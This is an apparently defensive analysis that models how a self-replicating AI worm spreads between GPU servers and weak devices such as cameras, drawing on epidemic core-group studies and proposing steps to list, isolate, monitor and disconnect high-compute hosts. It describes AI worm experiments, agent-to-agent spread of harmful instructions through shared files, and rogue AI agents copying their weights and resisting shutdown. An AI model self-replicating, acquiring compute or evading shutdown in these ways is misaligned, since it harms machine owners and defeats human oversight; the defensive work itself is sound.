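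Defenders could also target a wider group of hosts than the servers. Morita (2020), in *Type reproduction number for epidemic models on heterogeneous networks*, modelled campaigns that immunise only the best-connected members of a network. In his example, members have between 2 and 10,000 connections and R is 3, so a campaign that immunised members at random would have to cover two thirds of them. Restricting the campaign to better-connected members reduces the total number of immunisations needed, but if it covers only those with more than 29 connections, the infection survives even when all of them are immune. Close to that cut-off, the campaign needs the fewest immunisations but must reach almost every target. If it can reach only 80% of its targets, it has to include everyone with seven or more connections.

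The number of connections is not a perfect guide either. Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2010), in *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?*, applied the eigenvalue approach to networks of any shape and warn that protecting only the best-connected members will miss those that link separate groups. On an office network, that link might be a single camera connected to both the guest Wi-Fi and the server room. A two-type matrix does not distinguish it from the rest of the 9,900 cameras.

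### Which machine caused the infection?

The matrix relies on two assumptions that an AI worm may violate. One is that hosts act independently, so that twice as many infected cameras cause twice as many infections. The other is that protecting servers doesn't change k_LL, the number of other cameras that an infected camera infects. Both fail in the Toronto prototype because copies on weak devices rely on GPU machines for their reasoning.

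Suppose one server can do the reasoning for 30 new infections while it is infected. Ten cameras relying on it can cause an average of three infections each, but a hundred can cause only 0.3 each, so no single value of k_LL describes both cases. Guan and colleagues also designed the copies to share passwords and to send requests to another GPU machine when one is overloaded, so an infection can depend on several machines at once.

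This makes it unclear which host to credit. Say a server infects ten cameras, and those ten infect 12 more using the server's model, which uses up the server's capacity. Two analysts can record these events correctly and get different values of k_LL. One records which machine launched each attack, finds that ten cameras caused 12 infections, and writes k_LL = 1.2. At that value, protecting the servers can't work. The other records which machine did the reasoning, credits all 22 camera infections to the server, and writes k_LL = 0. If each of the 22 cameras leads to 0.2 server infections as before, T_G = 0.8 + 4.4 = 5.2, and protecting 81 of the 100 servers is enough.

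If cameras can do nothing without a server, the second method is right for this decision, because protecting the servers prevents all 22 infections. k_LL should include only the infections that cameras can cause unaided, with one exception. If the reasoning comes from a GPU outside the network, defenders can't protect that machine, so the infections it supports also belong in k_LL unless defenders can block the connection.

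Shared reasoning might also make it harder to remove an established worm than to keep a new one out. Once a worm has captured many servers, each camera may wait less time for an answer, so every infected host would spread the worm better than at the start. Roberts reviews disease models in which infectiousness rises with the number already infected. In some of these models, the infection can't invade while R is below 1 but can persist at the same R once it is widespread. Nobody has tested whether AI worms behave this way. If they do, protecting 80 servers could be enough before an outbreak but too few during one.

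### What early growth hides

A large study of ordinary malware suggests that an outbreak's growth rate in its first days will often mislead defenders who, without measured entries, use it to estimate R. Muchnik, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2020), in *Initial growth rates of malware epidemics fail to predict their reach*, used reports from Microsoft's Defender antivirus, which ran on more than half a billion computers. They followed 139,962 malware strains that each reached more than 200 machines over 21 months in 2017 and 2018, and examined nearly 30 million infections from the strains' first 72 hours.

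Computers differed enormously in how often they caught malware. Most reported no infections during the study, while the most frequently infected 0.6% accounted for 10% of all infections. A new strain typically started among these infection-prone machines and spread quickly. It then reached machines that were harder to infect, and its infectivity fell. Estimates based on early growth were therefore too high for both the reproduction number and the number of machines the strain would eventually infect. Most strains infected a few thousand machines or fewer, and among these, the ones that grew fastest at first tended to end up smaller.

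An early estimate of k_LL would probably be too high as well, since the first cameras compromised are likely to be the easiest to compromise. That error would lead defenders to protect more machines than necessary, which is safer than protecting too few.

In the few very large outbreaks, by contrast, early growth did correlate with final reach, and relatively few of the infection-prone machines were infected. Muchnik and colleagues conclude that protecting those machines would work well against the vast majority of malware but poorly against the largest outbreaks. They also found that the kind of machine infected in the first 72 hours was an excellent predictor of which strains would spread widely. Infections on well-kept machines with no previous infections are therefore a worse sign for a defender than rapid early growth.

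The study is a limited guide to AI worms. It covered Windows computers but not cameras or routers, and it pooled malware that spreads by email, web pages and direct file transfer. The strains also didn't need hosts with GPUs. An AI worm that can adapt its attack to each machine might be less confined to the easiest targets, which would make it more like the exceptional strains, but this is speculation.

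### The entries nobody has measured

No published experiment provides any of the four entries for an AI worm on a network of real servers and weak devices. Guan and colleagues came closest, because they recorded which machine infected which in all 15 runs. Their main text doesn't break the infections down by type of host, and a breakdown would not help much, because the five machines designated as GPU hosts had no GPUs.

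Even an overall R is hard to extract from those runs. The worm copied itself to 20.4 hosts on average, which makes 21.4 infected hosts including the one it started from, or 20.4/21.4 = 0.95 infections per infected host. Any finished outbreak that starts from one machine gives a figure just under 1, because every infected host except the first was infected exactly once, so 0.95 doesn't show that the worm was about to die out. A useful estimate has to come from the early rounds, before the worm runs out of targets.

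*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* could help estimate only k_GG, and only if we knew how many targets a copy finds, which the experiments didn't measure. Zhou and Freeman's work with emulated Android devices is relevant to k_LL, but a model too large to run on such devices directed the spread, so the result doesn't show what k_LL would be without that model's help.

Several papers from 2026 apply epidemic models to AI, but they model a malicious message or an unsafe plan passing from one AI agent to another, not the infection of machines. *AgentWorm* (2026) gives reproduction numbers between 2.0 and 4.2, calculated by multiplying measured success rates of 40% to 84% by an assumed five contacts per agent. With two contacts, the lower figure would be 0.8 and the outbreak would fade. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026)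 found that agents carried out harmful actions in 40% to 95% of test runs after receiving another agent's unsafe work in progress, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. They measured the chance that one exposure succeeds, but did not demonstrate a chain of agents passing the behaviour on unaided.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) comes closer to the measurement defenders need. It counts how many other agents each infected agent went on to infect, and reports R separately for earlier and later periods. A few agents caused most of the infections, and R fell below 1 as fewer uninfected agents remained. Repeating these counts on a test network with real GPU servers, and sorting them by type of host, would fill in the whole matrix.

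The unaided k_LL is the most useful entry to measure first, and defenders don't need to know it exactly. In the invented network, a team that is sure it can protect 95 of the 100 servers can stop the worm if k_LL is below about 0.89. If the team is sure of only 90, k_LL must be below about 0.78.

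## What past targeting of high-spread groups achieved

Nobody has yet tried to stop an AI worm by protecting its high-compute hosts. But health workers have focused on small groups of efficient spreaders since the 1970s, and network researchers have simulated the same approach. Some of these efforts did well and others didn't, and the reasons help in judging a plan that protects 80 servers and leaves 9,900 cameras unprotected.

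### The core group in gonorrhoea

In the early 1970s, the prevailing view in the United States was that gonorrhoea was a problem for the whole population. A national programme that started in 1972 therefore tested as many women as possible for infections without symptoms. Hethcote and Yorke (1984), in *Modeling Gonorrhea in a Population with a Core Group*, argued from rough national figures that a much smaller group had to be sustaining the disease. About 20 million people were at risk, and about 2 million infections occurred each year. If an infection lasted a month, about 167,000 people were infected at any given time, less than 1% of those at risk.

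Catching gonorrhoea once doesn't make a person immune, so the disease stops growing only when infected people often meet partners who already have it. With under 1% of partners infected, this would almost never happen. Hethcote and Yorke concluded that there must be a group, which they called the core, in which at least a fifth of people had gonorrhoea at any time. If half of all current infections were in the core, it would have about 417,000 members, or 2% of the people at risk.

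In a two-group model, core members have a new partner every 5 days and everyone else has one every 50. An infection lasts 25 days in both groups, so on average an infected core member exposes 5 people and an infected person outside the core exposes 0.5. The core has 13% of the cases but causes 60% of all infections.

Hethcote and Yorke then imagined curing and immunising the whole core at once. People outside it would go on infecting each other, but each case would cause fewer than one new infection on average, so gonorrhoea would die out everywhere. The type reproduction number gives a lower target. With their figures it is 1.43 for the core, so immunising just over 30% of core members would be enough. That is about 0.6% of the population, compared with 20% if health workers immunised people at random.

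*Identifying a sufficient core group for trachoma transmission* turns this thought experiment into a definition: a group is a core group if ending transmission within it eventually eliminates the disease from the entire community. By that definition, GPU servers are a core group for an AI worm that cannot spread without them, but not for one that would only spread more slowly.

Health workers can't tell by looking who belongs to the core, but they can use recent infection as a guide. Core members catch gonorrhoea far more often than other people, so a recent patient is much more likely to belong to the core than someone chosen at random. Hethcote and Yorke calculated how much using this guide would improve three kinds of control.

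| Measure | Less focused version | Cases prevented per person | More focused version | Cases prevented per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | People chosen at random | 0.17 | Patients treated a few weeks earlier | 0.67 |
| Tracing and curing contacts | People the patient may have infected | 5.3 | The person who infected the patient | 12.3 |
| A hypothetical vaccine | People chosen at random | 1.5 | Patients who have just had treatment | 7.3 |

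The totals include later infections in the same chain, which is why curing one person can prevent twelve cases. Tracing backwards works better because 60% of the people who passed on an infection are core members, compared with only 13% of the people who caught one. A defender who finds an infected camera could likewise look first for the machine that infected it.

In 1975 the US programme began retesting patients four to six weeks after treatment. Clinics found that about 5% to 20% of these patients had gonorrhoea again. Indiana redirected its resources to this group in 1976, although results varied from place to place. The figures in the table come from equations, so they do not measure how much the 1975 change reduced gonorrhoea in practice.

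A more detailed model shows that it matters how health workers find infected people. *Modeling Gonorrhea in a Population Divided into Eight Groups*, by Hethcote and Yorke, separates men from women and infections with symptoms from those without. In the model, curing a woman did the most good if health workers had found her by asking diagnosed men which woman had infected them. Curing a woman found through ordinary screening did less good, and curing one found among the women those men might have infected did the least. Screening probably did better than this last method because it tends to find long-lasting infections, which have more time to spread.

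### One host in five

In *Heterogeneities in the transmission of infectious agents* (1997), Woolhouse, Dye and colleagues looked for a similar concentration in ten data sets on contact rates. Three covered insect bites, five covered contact with water containing snails that transmit a parasite, and two covered sexual partners. The researchers calculated that removing the most exposed 20% of individuals or households would cut R by more than 80% in nine of the ten. The exception was a French survey of sexual behaviour over one year, in which only 13% of adults had a new partner.

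The concentration is so strong because frequent contact raises both a person's chance of catching an infection and the number of people they expose. Someone who changes partners ten times as often as average is ten times as likely to catch an infection and then exposes ten times as many people, so they contribute 100 times as much to R. Woolhouse and colleagues assumed that the two effects are perfectly correlated, and they acknowledge that this gives an upper estimate for the snail-borne parasites.

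An 80% cut lowers an R of 4 to 0.8, which ends the outbreak, but it lowers an R of 10 only to 2, which is not enough. Woolhouse and colleagues also warn that a programme will do much less than expected if it misses part of the core. If R is 4 and the programme misses the hosts responsible for a quarter of the core's contribution, R falls only to 1.6 and the infection keeps spreading. They think the decision to target the core should depend on the cost of finding and treating it compared with treating everybody, and they complain that public health research had few figures on this.

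The core also has to stay the same long enough for someone to act on the list. In the two malaria data sets, the same households kept attracting the most mosquitoes for a year or more, but Woolhouse and colleagues had no comparable data on sexual behaviour. *Pareto rules for malaria super-spreaders and super-spreading* reports that about 10% of people received 90% of the mosquito bites at the site where malaria was least common, out of three in Uganda. But roughly half of the variation in biting came from chance fluctuations in the environment rather than lasting differences between people. The researchers therefore expect only modest gains from targeting super-spreaders, since many people who were super-spreaders last month will not be next month.

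A GPU server is easier to target in this respect because it remains a GPU server from month to month, and a defender can identify it from purchase records before any outbreak. The high-spread group can still grow without anyone buying a machine, because a smaller model may run on hardware that was too weak for the previous one.

### Nairobi and Vancouver

One of the most favourable results comes from a low-income area of Nairobi, where a health programme had enrolled more than 1,000 women who sold sex. Most of them already had HIV. From 1985 the programme treated their other sexually transmitted infections and promoted condoms. Moses, Plummer and colleagues (1991), in *Controlling HIV in Africa*, estimated that the programme prevented between 6,000 and 10,000 HIV infections a year among clients and their other partners. It cost about $77,000 a year, or $8 to $12 for each infection prevented.

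The researchers calculated the number of prevented infections from estimates of how many clients the women had, how often they used condoms and how easily HIV spreads. They did not count infections with and without the programme. Even if their figure is several times too high, the cost per infection prevented would still be very low.

Most of the women already had HIV, so the benefit came mainly from reducing transmission from them to their clients. Clients would otherwise have carried the virus to people who had no direct contact with the core, and *Impact of High-Risk Sex and Focused Interventions in Heterosexual HIV Epidemics* calls men in this position a bridge population. The equivalent on a computer network would be to restrict which machines a GPU server can contact, so that it infects fewer others even if the worm gets in.

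Vancouver tried a more ambitious approach, mass treatment, during a syphilis outbreak. Between mid-1997 and the end of 1999, British Columbia's rate rose from under 0.5 to 3.4 cases per 100,000 people, and in Vancouver's Downtown Eastside it passed 150. About 42% of cases involved people who sold sex or their clients. Health workers spent two years increasing testing, education and contact tracing, without success. *Mass Treatment/Prophylaxis During an Outbreak of Infectious Syphilis in Vancouver, British Columbia* (Rekart, Patrick and colleagues, 2000) reports that patients named an average of 1.5 contacts each, and staff traced and treated only half of those. Many contacts were anonymous, and people in the neighbourhood kept to a code of silence.

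The province then decided to treat everyone at risk within a short period. In two rounds, in January and February 2000, a programme led by street nurses delivered more than 7,000 doses of the antibiotic azithromycin. Participants could take extra doses to people who avoided health services, such as pimps and drug dealers. Clients of sex workers had their own drop-in sites. The organisers hoped the drug would stay in people's bodies long enough to make the whole group temporarily resistant to infection, so that the disease could not spread. They expected it to cure few existing infections.

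Rekart, Patrick and colleagues (2003) reported in *Targeted mass treatment for syphilis with oral azithromycin* that cases later rebounded, most likely because the protection wore off. Treated people still met their partners in the same ways, and could catch syphilis again from anyone the programme had missed or from someone arriving with a new infection. The organisers had collected almost no information about participants, to encourage people to take part, so it was hard to know how much of the core group they had treated.

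If servers are cleaned without closing the hole that let the worm in, the outbreak can grow back. Suppose each infection leads to two new ones (R = 2) and a clean-up removes 95 of 100 infections. The remaining five lead to 10, then 20, 40, 80 and 160, so the outbreak passes its old size within five rounds.

Repeated treatment has done better against trachoma, an eye infection concentrated in children. *Identifying a sufficient core group for trachoma transmission* describes a study that found essentially no infection in adults after three years of repeatedly treating children. Age made the core group easy to identify. But a smaller group may need more frequent treatment. One modelling study suggested that treating all children under 10 once a year could eventually eliminate trachoma, but treating only those under 5 might require four rounds a year.

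### Hubs in computer networks

A hub, a machine with links to many others, is a computer network's equivalent of a person with many partners. In *Immunization of complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated infections on networks of 10,000 to a million nodes. In one kind, called scale-free, most nodes have a few links and a small number have a great many. Immunising the best-connected 16% of nodes in these networks ended the infection. With random immunisation, the infection persisted even when half the nodes were immune.

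Their formula for random immunisation shows why. The infection dies out only if the immune share exceeds

1 − (average number of links) / (λ × average of the squared number of links)

where λ is the rate of infection divided by the rate of recovery. The square appears for the reason it did with sexual partners: a hub is easier to reach and also reaches more nodes itself.

In two invented networks, nodes average six links and λ is 0.25, the value in the simulations. In the first, every node has six links, so the average squared number of links is 36 and defenders must immunise a third of the nodes. In the second, 1% of nodes have 303 links and the rest have 3, so the average squared number is about 927 and random immunisation must cover 97% of nodes. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's method for targeted immunisation implies that protecting only the 1% is enough in the second network.

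In an infinitely large scale-free network, the threshold for random immunisation reaches 100%. Real networks are finite, and the researchers estimate a threshold of about 71% for 10,000 nodes and 81% for a million. These estimates are only rough, since the researchers' approximate formula for targeted immunisation gives 7% at the simulation's settings, less than half of the 16% they observed.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani also ran the simulation on a real map of the Internet with 6,313 nodes. Immunising a random quarter of them cut the infection level by less than half, while immunising a very small share, chosen for having the most links, eliminated lasting infection. On a third network, where all nodes had similar numbers of links, defenders had to immunise about 38% of nodes whether they chose them at random or by number of links.

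The evenly connected case matters for AI worms because many office networks, like the Toronto group's test network, let every machine contact every other. Such a network has no hubs to protect. If protecting its GPU servers works better than protecting the same number of printers, the reason can't be that the servers reach more machines.

To target hubs, a defender also needs to know where they are. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2015) notes that this information is often unavailable and describes an alternative, which is to choose nodes at random and immunise a neighbour of each. Because hubs have so many links, this method finds them without a map of the network. In the second invented network, a neighbour chosen this way has about a 50% chance of being a hub, compared with 1% for a randomly chosen node.

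But the best spreaders are not always the best nodes to protect. A node deep inside a tightly connected cluster can start a large outbreak, but removing it may achieve little because the infection can take other paths through the cluster. Prakash and colleagues warn that nodes with few links can matter more if they join separate clusters. According to Pastor-Satorras and colleagues, choosing nodes whose removal splits a network into parts of similar size can stop an infection with far fewer immunisations than choosing the best-connected nodes. A network administrator can do this by dividing an office network into sections and controlling the few connections between them.

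### A few large internet providers

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani thought that protecting the Internet would require a global organisation to secure a small set of busy routers or domains, but they could not see how such an organisation would operate. Internet service providers are the closest existing substitute. In *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation*, Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues (2010) used addresses that sent spam as a sign of infected machines, and found that 50 providers had around half of the world's infected machines on their networks.

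In a simulation by Hofmeyr, Moore and colleagues (2011), *Modeling Internet-Scale Policies for Cleaning up Malware*, coordinated action against malware by the largest 0.2% of the networks that make up the Internet worked better than uncoordinated action by 30% of all networks. Blocking malicious traffic that passed through a network also appeared to work better than blocking only the traffic that started there. The simulation leaves out the difficulty of getting competing companies in different countries to cooperate.

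Large providers have many infected machines partly because they have many customers, and most of those machines are ordinary home devices. Working with 50 providers therefore reaches the low-power majority through a few organisations. This could make broad patching and cleaning easier, but these results provide little evidence about whether protecting a few powerful GPU machines would stop a worm.

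### Agents that infect each other through files

The most recent evidence of concentrated spread comes from AI agents. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026), a harmful instruction passed between AI assistants through documents their users shared, without the assistants messaging each other directly. No model weights moved between machines, so this was not the kind of AI worm that needs GPU hosts.

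In the largest tests, researchers simulated groups of 30 assistants and started each outbreak with three contaminated files. Across 12 runs, 53% of infected assistants infected no others, and the 20% that spread the infection most caused 69% of transmissions. Each of the three biggest spreaders was the assistant whose files the others in its run read most.

Chance explains some of this concentration. Each infected assistant in these runs caused roughly 0.9 further infections on average. If all of them had been equally good spreaders and infections had occurred at random, about 41% would still have infected nobody, and the top 20% would have caused a little over half of the transmissions. The actual distribution was more uneven, and the link with readership suggests a lasting cause. But because chance played a part, a defender who targeted likely spreaders in advance would probably prevent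 less than the 69% suggests.

Contact with contaminated files was also the limiting factor in the spread. An assistant that read one adopted the instruction 69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, but only 18% to 55% of the files that uninfected assistants read were contaminated.

A single file sometimes mattered more than any one assistant. In one run, 22 of the 30 infections traced back to one document, which infected 14 assistants directly over 41 time steps. Those assistants then passed the instruction to others. Wiping an infected assistant's memory would not have stopped this, because the assistant could have caught the instruction again from a file still in circulation. The researchers suggest screening the most widely shared files first.

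All the assistants in a run used the same model, and none depended on another for its reasoning. The study therefore supports targeting by contact, as the disease studies do, but provides no evidence about targeting by computing power.

### Contacts and computing power

The people in Hethcote and Yorke's core and the hubs in a scale-free network spread infection because they have many contacts. A GPU server matters to the spread of an AI worm because it can run the model, though it may have no more connections than a printer on the same network.

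The distinction affects how much a defender gains. For example, a network might have 10,000 hosts, 100 of them servers, with infections spreading at random in proportion to each host's exposure.

| How the servers differ from other hosts | Fall in R from protecting all 100 |
|---|---|
| 10 times as likely to catch the worm, and infect 10 times as many hosts | 50% |
| As likely as others to catch it, but infect 10 times as many hosts | 9% |
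| As likely as others to catch it, but infect 100 times as many hosts | 50% |

The first row describes a hub, and the squaring effect applies to it. The other two describe a machine that is no easier to reach than others but does more damage once infected. Without extra exposure, that machine needs a hundredfold advantage to matter as much as a hub with a tenfold advantage.

Differences that large occur in nature. *Quantifying the Contribution of Hosts with Different Parasite Concentrations to the Transmission* examines visceral leishmaniasis, which sandflies carry, in northern Ethiopia. About 3% of infected people were responsible for about 60% of transmission because their blood had a high concentration of parasites. The researchers stress that the 20/80 rule refers to contact rates, whereas their result is about infectiousness. This makes the result a closer parallel to GPU servers than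 sex work or network hubs are, although health workers can identify the 3% only by testing people who are already infected.

Even this parallel fails for a worm like the Toronto prototype, whose copies on weak devices rely on GPU machines for reasoning. Vaccinating one person does not make another infected person less infectious. But if the worm has no other source of reasoning, protecting the last GPU server it can reach would leave every infected camera unable to attack. Protecting the GPU servers could therefore achieve more than the disease results suggest.

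Partly clearing a worm from GPU servers may achieve less than partly immunising a core group against a disease. In the gonorrhoea model, immunising half the core lowers R from 1.25 to 0.83, and every person immunised contributes to the fall. GPU servers, however, can take over each other's work. Suppose a worm has captured 100 servers, each able to do the reasoning for 30 new infections a day, while infected cameras can find only 1,000 vulnerable machines a day. The servers have enough capacity for 3,000 infections a day, so cleaning 66 of them leaves enough for 1,020 and need not slow the spread. Each further server cleaned would slow it. Woolhouse and colleagues' warning about missing part of the core applies even more strongly to GPU servers.

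The disease and hub results apply best where the high-compute hosts are also well connected, such as a shared GPU server that hundreds of employees log in to. They apply poorly to a video editor's workstation that few other machines contact. A defender ranking machines by connections would put that workstation near the bottom, even though it might be able to run a worm's model for every infected camera in the building. A router would rank near the top, although it cannot run the model. Defenders therefore need to identify separately which machines could run the model and which connect otherwise separate parts of the network.

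## Protecting the high-compute hosts

To keep an AI worm off the machines that could run its model, defenders have to list those machines and find out who is responsible for each. They also have to close access that nobody needs, separate the machines from low-power devices, watch for unexpected inference, and be ready to disconnect them. The list comes first because defenders can't apply the other steps to a machine they have missed.

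| Step | Company or university | Cloud provider | Home user |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the hosts | Search purchase records and scan the network | Use its record of what it rents out | Check how much memory the graphics card has |
| Find the owners | Name one person for each machine | Look up the customer | Already known |
| Close exposure | Put model software behind a firewall and a login | Warn customers and ship safer defaults | Make model software reachable only from the PC itself |
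| Isolate | Put servers and small devices in separate network sections | Keep customers' networks apart | Put cameras and TV boxes on the guest Wi-Fi |
| Watch | Compare GPU use with the normal workload | Check power and traffic | Notice a graphics card working hard for no reason |
| Disconnect | Agree in advance who may order it | Suspend the machine | Unplug it |

Nobody has tested this sequence against an AI worm, and the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

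### How scarce the hosts are

The number of high-compute hosts depends on how much memory the worm's model needs. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around a terabyte. The models in the worm experiments were much smaller.

| Model | Memory needed for the weights | Hardware that could hold it |
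|---|---|---|
| The top open-weight models | About 1,000 GB | Several data-centre GPUs working together |
| The Toronto worm's model | Up to 80 GB | One data-centre GPU |
| A 27-billion-parameter model at one or two bytes per weight | 27 to 54 GB | One data-centre GPU, or at the low end a 32 GB gaming card |
| The same model at half a byte per weight | About 14 GB | A gaming card with 16 or 24 GB |

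No published experiment has shown a worm using the compressed model in the last row, so counting 16 GB cards as high-compute is a cautious assumption.

A few companies own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies about 20 million worldwide. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

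That leaves roughly 24%, the equivalent of nearly 5 million H100s, for everyone else. Epoch AI has no definitive breakdown of these owners, and there appears to be no published count of the GPUs on company networks. Even if a single hospital has few high-compute hosts, there are many worldwide.

The best evidence on home computers comes from a monthly survey of people who use Steam, an online shop for PC games. TechRadar (2026) reports that 36% of those surveyed in July 2026 had a graphics card with at least 16 GB of memory, and tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* gives 5.43% for cards with 24 GB. The share with exactly 16 GB had risen to 25.9%, from 6.8% in August 2025. TechRadar cautions that the results vary with how Steam distributes the survey, so some of that rise may not be real. Gamers also have better graphics cards than most households.

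### Drawing up the list

A company can start looking for its high-compute hosts in its purchase records, but these may not show a workstation that a design team bought for itself or a cloud GPU that someone rented on a company card. University research groups often buy GPUs with their own grants, so a central IT department may have to ask each group what it has.

The list should set its threshold by GPU memory and record which model that threshold assumes. It should also give each machine's normal workload, so that the people watching for unexpected inference have a baseline.

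The plan can fail if defenders overlook even a few servers. In the invented network with 100 GPU servers, they had to protect at least 80. If their list includes 85 of the servers and the protection works on 90% of those, they protect only about 76, and the worm can still spread. If the list includes 90, they protect 81, which is just enough.

### Who owns the exposed machines

Two long-running surveys have counted public servers running Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 hosts over 293 days. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year and found 152,137 addresses in total. On the last day, in February 2026, they found only 16,059.

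The smaller number is the better guide to what a worm could find at any one time. The larger numbers include machines that were online only briefly (SentinelLABS saw 36% of its hosts just once) and can include the same machine more than once if its address changes. But neither survey could detect servers behind a firewall, which a worm already inside the network may be able to reach.

An exposed server may not be a high-compute host. The most common model in Xu and colleagues' data takes up 271 megabytes, so an ordinary laptop could run it. In the other survey, the most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of hosts. Neither survey measured GPU memory, so we don't know how many of these machines could run a worm's model.

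Ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for 46.69% of Xu and colleagues' observations, which give more weight to addresses that stayed online longer. These companies know who their customers are and can warn them. But if exposed GPU servers were distributed in the same way and the ten companies secured all of theirs, the type reproduction number for servers would fall by 46.69%. That would end an outbreak only if the number had been below about 1.9. In the invented network, it would fall from 4.8 to 2.6.

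The rest are harder to reach. SentinelLABS found 56% of hosts on the networks of fixed-line telecoms companies, which include home internet providers, but under a broader grouping of the networks, telecoms and homes accounted for only 32%. Between 16% and 19% of hosts, depending on the method, could not be classified at all, and nobody can send a warning to an owner they can't identify.

Home machines seem to stay exposed for less time than hosted ones. Among addresses that Xu and colleagues saw on only one day, 8.5% had names typical of home internet providers, compared with 1.1% of those seen on more than 180 days. The share with names of smaller hosting companies rose from 3.8% to 20.7% between the same two groups. These figures are incomplete because many addresses had no name, but they suggest contacting hosting companies first.

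### Closing unnecessary exposure

Ollama comes without a login, and some common ways of installing it make it reachable from the internet unless a firewall blocks access. Xu and colleagues advise owners to limit access to the machine itself or a private network, and to require a login for any remote access.

Attackers already target AI hardware that is open in this way. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a campaign against Ray, an open-source program that distributes AI work across a cluster of machines. Criminals took over exposed clusters, mainly to mine cryptocurrency, and the malware spread by itself from one cluster to the next. One captured cluster had a terabyte of memory. Several criminal groups were fighting over the same machines, so exposed GPU clusters are evidently found quickly.

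More than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet in November 2025, up from a few thousand when the same security company, Oligo, reported an earlier campaign in March 2024. Some were decoys set up to attract attackers, and Lumelsky and Elbaz don't say how many of the others had been compromised. The ShadowRay attackers seem to have used a language model to write some of their code, but there is no sign that a model directed the copies as they spread, so ShadowRay wasn't an AI worm in the sense used here.

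No patch existed for the weakness the campaign exploited. Ray's developers consider it a design feature that is safe on a closed network, and they tell users to provide their own security. The main defence available was therefore to block access to Ray from the public internet, which would have stopped any attacker coming from there.

Few owners of exposed servers install available fixes. Xu and colleagues followed addresses running versions of Ollama with known flaws. Depending on the flaw, 0.43% to 2.90% had updated by the end of the study, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. Among those that remained, fewer than one in ten had updated.

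New machines also keep arriving, so a single round of warnings would soon be obsolete. On an average day about 775 addresses appeared and 761 dropped out, and some of the new ones were running versions that were already out of date. Xu and colleagues therefore favour safer defaults from software developers and continual checks by cloud companies. This seems right given how few owners update, though the researchers didn't test whether owners would respond to warnings.

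### Isolating servers from small devices

Guan and colleagues propose three kinds of defence against worms like theirs: detecting the worm, finding and fixing weaknesses before it arrives, and limiting where it can go. For the third, they recommend zero-trust architecture, which checks the requester's identity and permissions every time access is requested, and micro-segmentation, which divides a network into small sections with controlled connections between them. They also suggest installing less software on each machine.

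The experiment didn't test any of these defences, and its network had no divisions between hosts, so it doesn't show how much isolation would have slowed the worm.

As a rough illustration, one infected server in the invented network infects 0.8 other servers directly and 4 more through cameras. To end the outbreak without securing any server, defenders would have to cut the 4 to below 0.2, a reduction of more than 95%. They could block more than 95% of infections in one direction, such as from cameras to servers, or 78% in each direction, which would leave 22% of 22%, or just under 5%.

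This works only because the worm can't keep spreading through the servers alone. If each infected server directly infected more than one other server, defenders would have to separate the servers from each other as well.

Isolation also helps against a worm whose copies on weak devices rely on GPU machines, because a camera that can't contact a server can't use that server's model, even if the worm has captured both. Defenders still have to stop cameras from contacting GPUs elsewhere, for example by letting each camera connect only to its maker's update service and the computer that stores its video.

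A company can do all this on its own network. A university will find it harder, because students and visiting researchers log in to shared clusters from their own laptops. Home users can use the guest network on many routers as a reasonable substitute.

### Watching for unexpected inference

Guan and colleagues point out that their prototype spreads more slowly than a traditional worm, which gives defenders more time to react. They expect this time to shrink as hardware and models improve.

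Their worm also left consistent traces on the network, but they deliberately did not try to hide it, and they warn that a criminal's worm could be much harder to detect. An alarm that catches the prototype may therefore miss a real attack.

ShadowRay is better evidence on this point because its operators were trying to stay hidden. Lumelsky and Elbaz found GPUs under heavy load while Ray's dashboard showed them as idle. The campaign may have been running since September 2024, more than a year before they identified it. Defenders should therefore compare a server's own usage data with an outside measurement, such as its electricity use or the cloud provider's records.

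How easily unusual use can be detected depends on the server's normal job. If a hospital's GPU server analyses scans during the day, a night of heavy use will stand out, but a few thousand extra requests to a busy chatbot's server may not. Barnett says that methods for telling what kind of work an AI chip is doing have not advanced beyond prototypes and demonstrations. He is writing about governments checking on each other, which is harder than a company checking its own servers.

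### Preparing to disconnect

Someone has to be able to order a server disconnected at any hour, and staff need to know beforehand what will stop working. A hospital, for example, might need a manual process for reading scans. Cutting a server's network connection is usually better than cutting its power, because investigators can then examine what was running.

The plan should cover all the listed servers at once, because captured servers can take over each other's work.

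SentinelLABS notes that a cloud company can disable a rented machine, cancel its login details or block its traffic. In homes and at small hosting companies, the owner may be the only one who can do this.

When defenders remove attackers' code repositories but not the captured machines, the attackers can quickly set up new repositories, as they did in ShadowRay. Oligo reported the attackers' account on GitLab, a code-hosting site, and it was gone on 5 November. By 10 November the attackers had a new repository on GitHub, a similar site. When that went down on 17 November, they replaced it the same day and could still use the exposed clusters.

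### Could authorities shut down the rest?

Some owners will take none of these steps. In 2024, two years before the worm experiments, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed how rogue AI agents might obtain computing power and whether authorities could shut them down. Barnett cites the analysis in saying that such agents might acquire computing power, copy their weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to stop them. An agent with money could rent GPUs instead of breaking into hosts, but renting would at least create a customer account that the cloud company could investigate and close.

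Most later writing is pessimistic about a complete shutdown. Barnett thinks shutting down a catastrophically dangerous model of this kind could be extraordinarily difficult. He cites a 2025 RAND report that considered disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, or trying to shut down the global internet. He adds that even these measures might fail, since some data centres have shielding. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that no party could enforce a shutdown once a self-copying population was loose, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* states that there would be "no single off switch".

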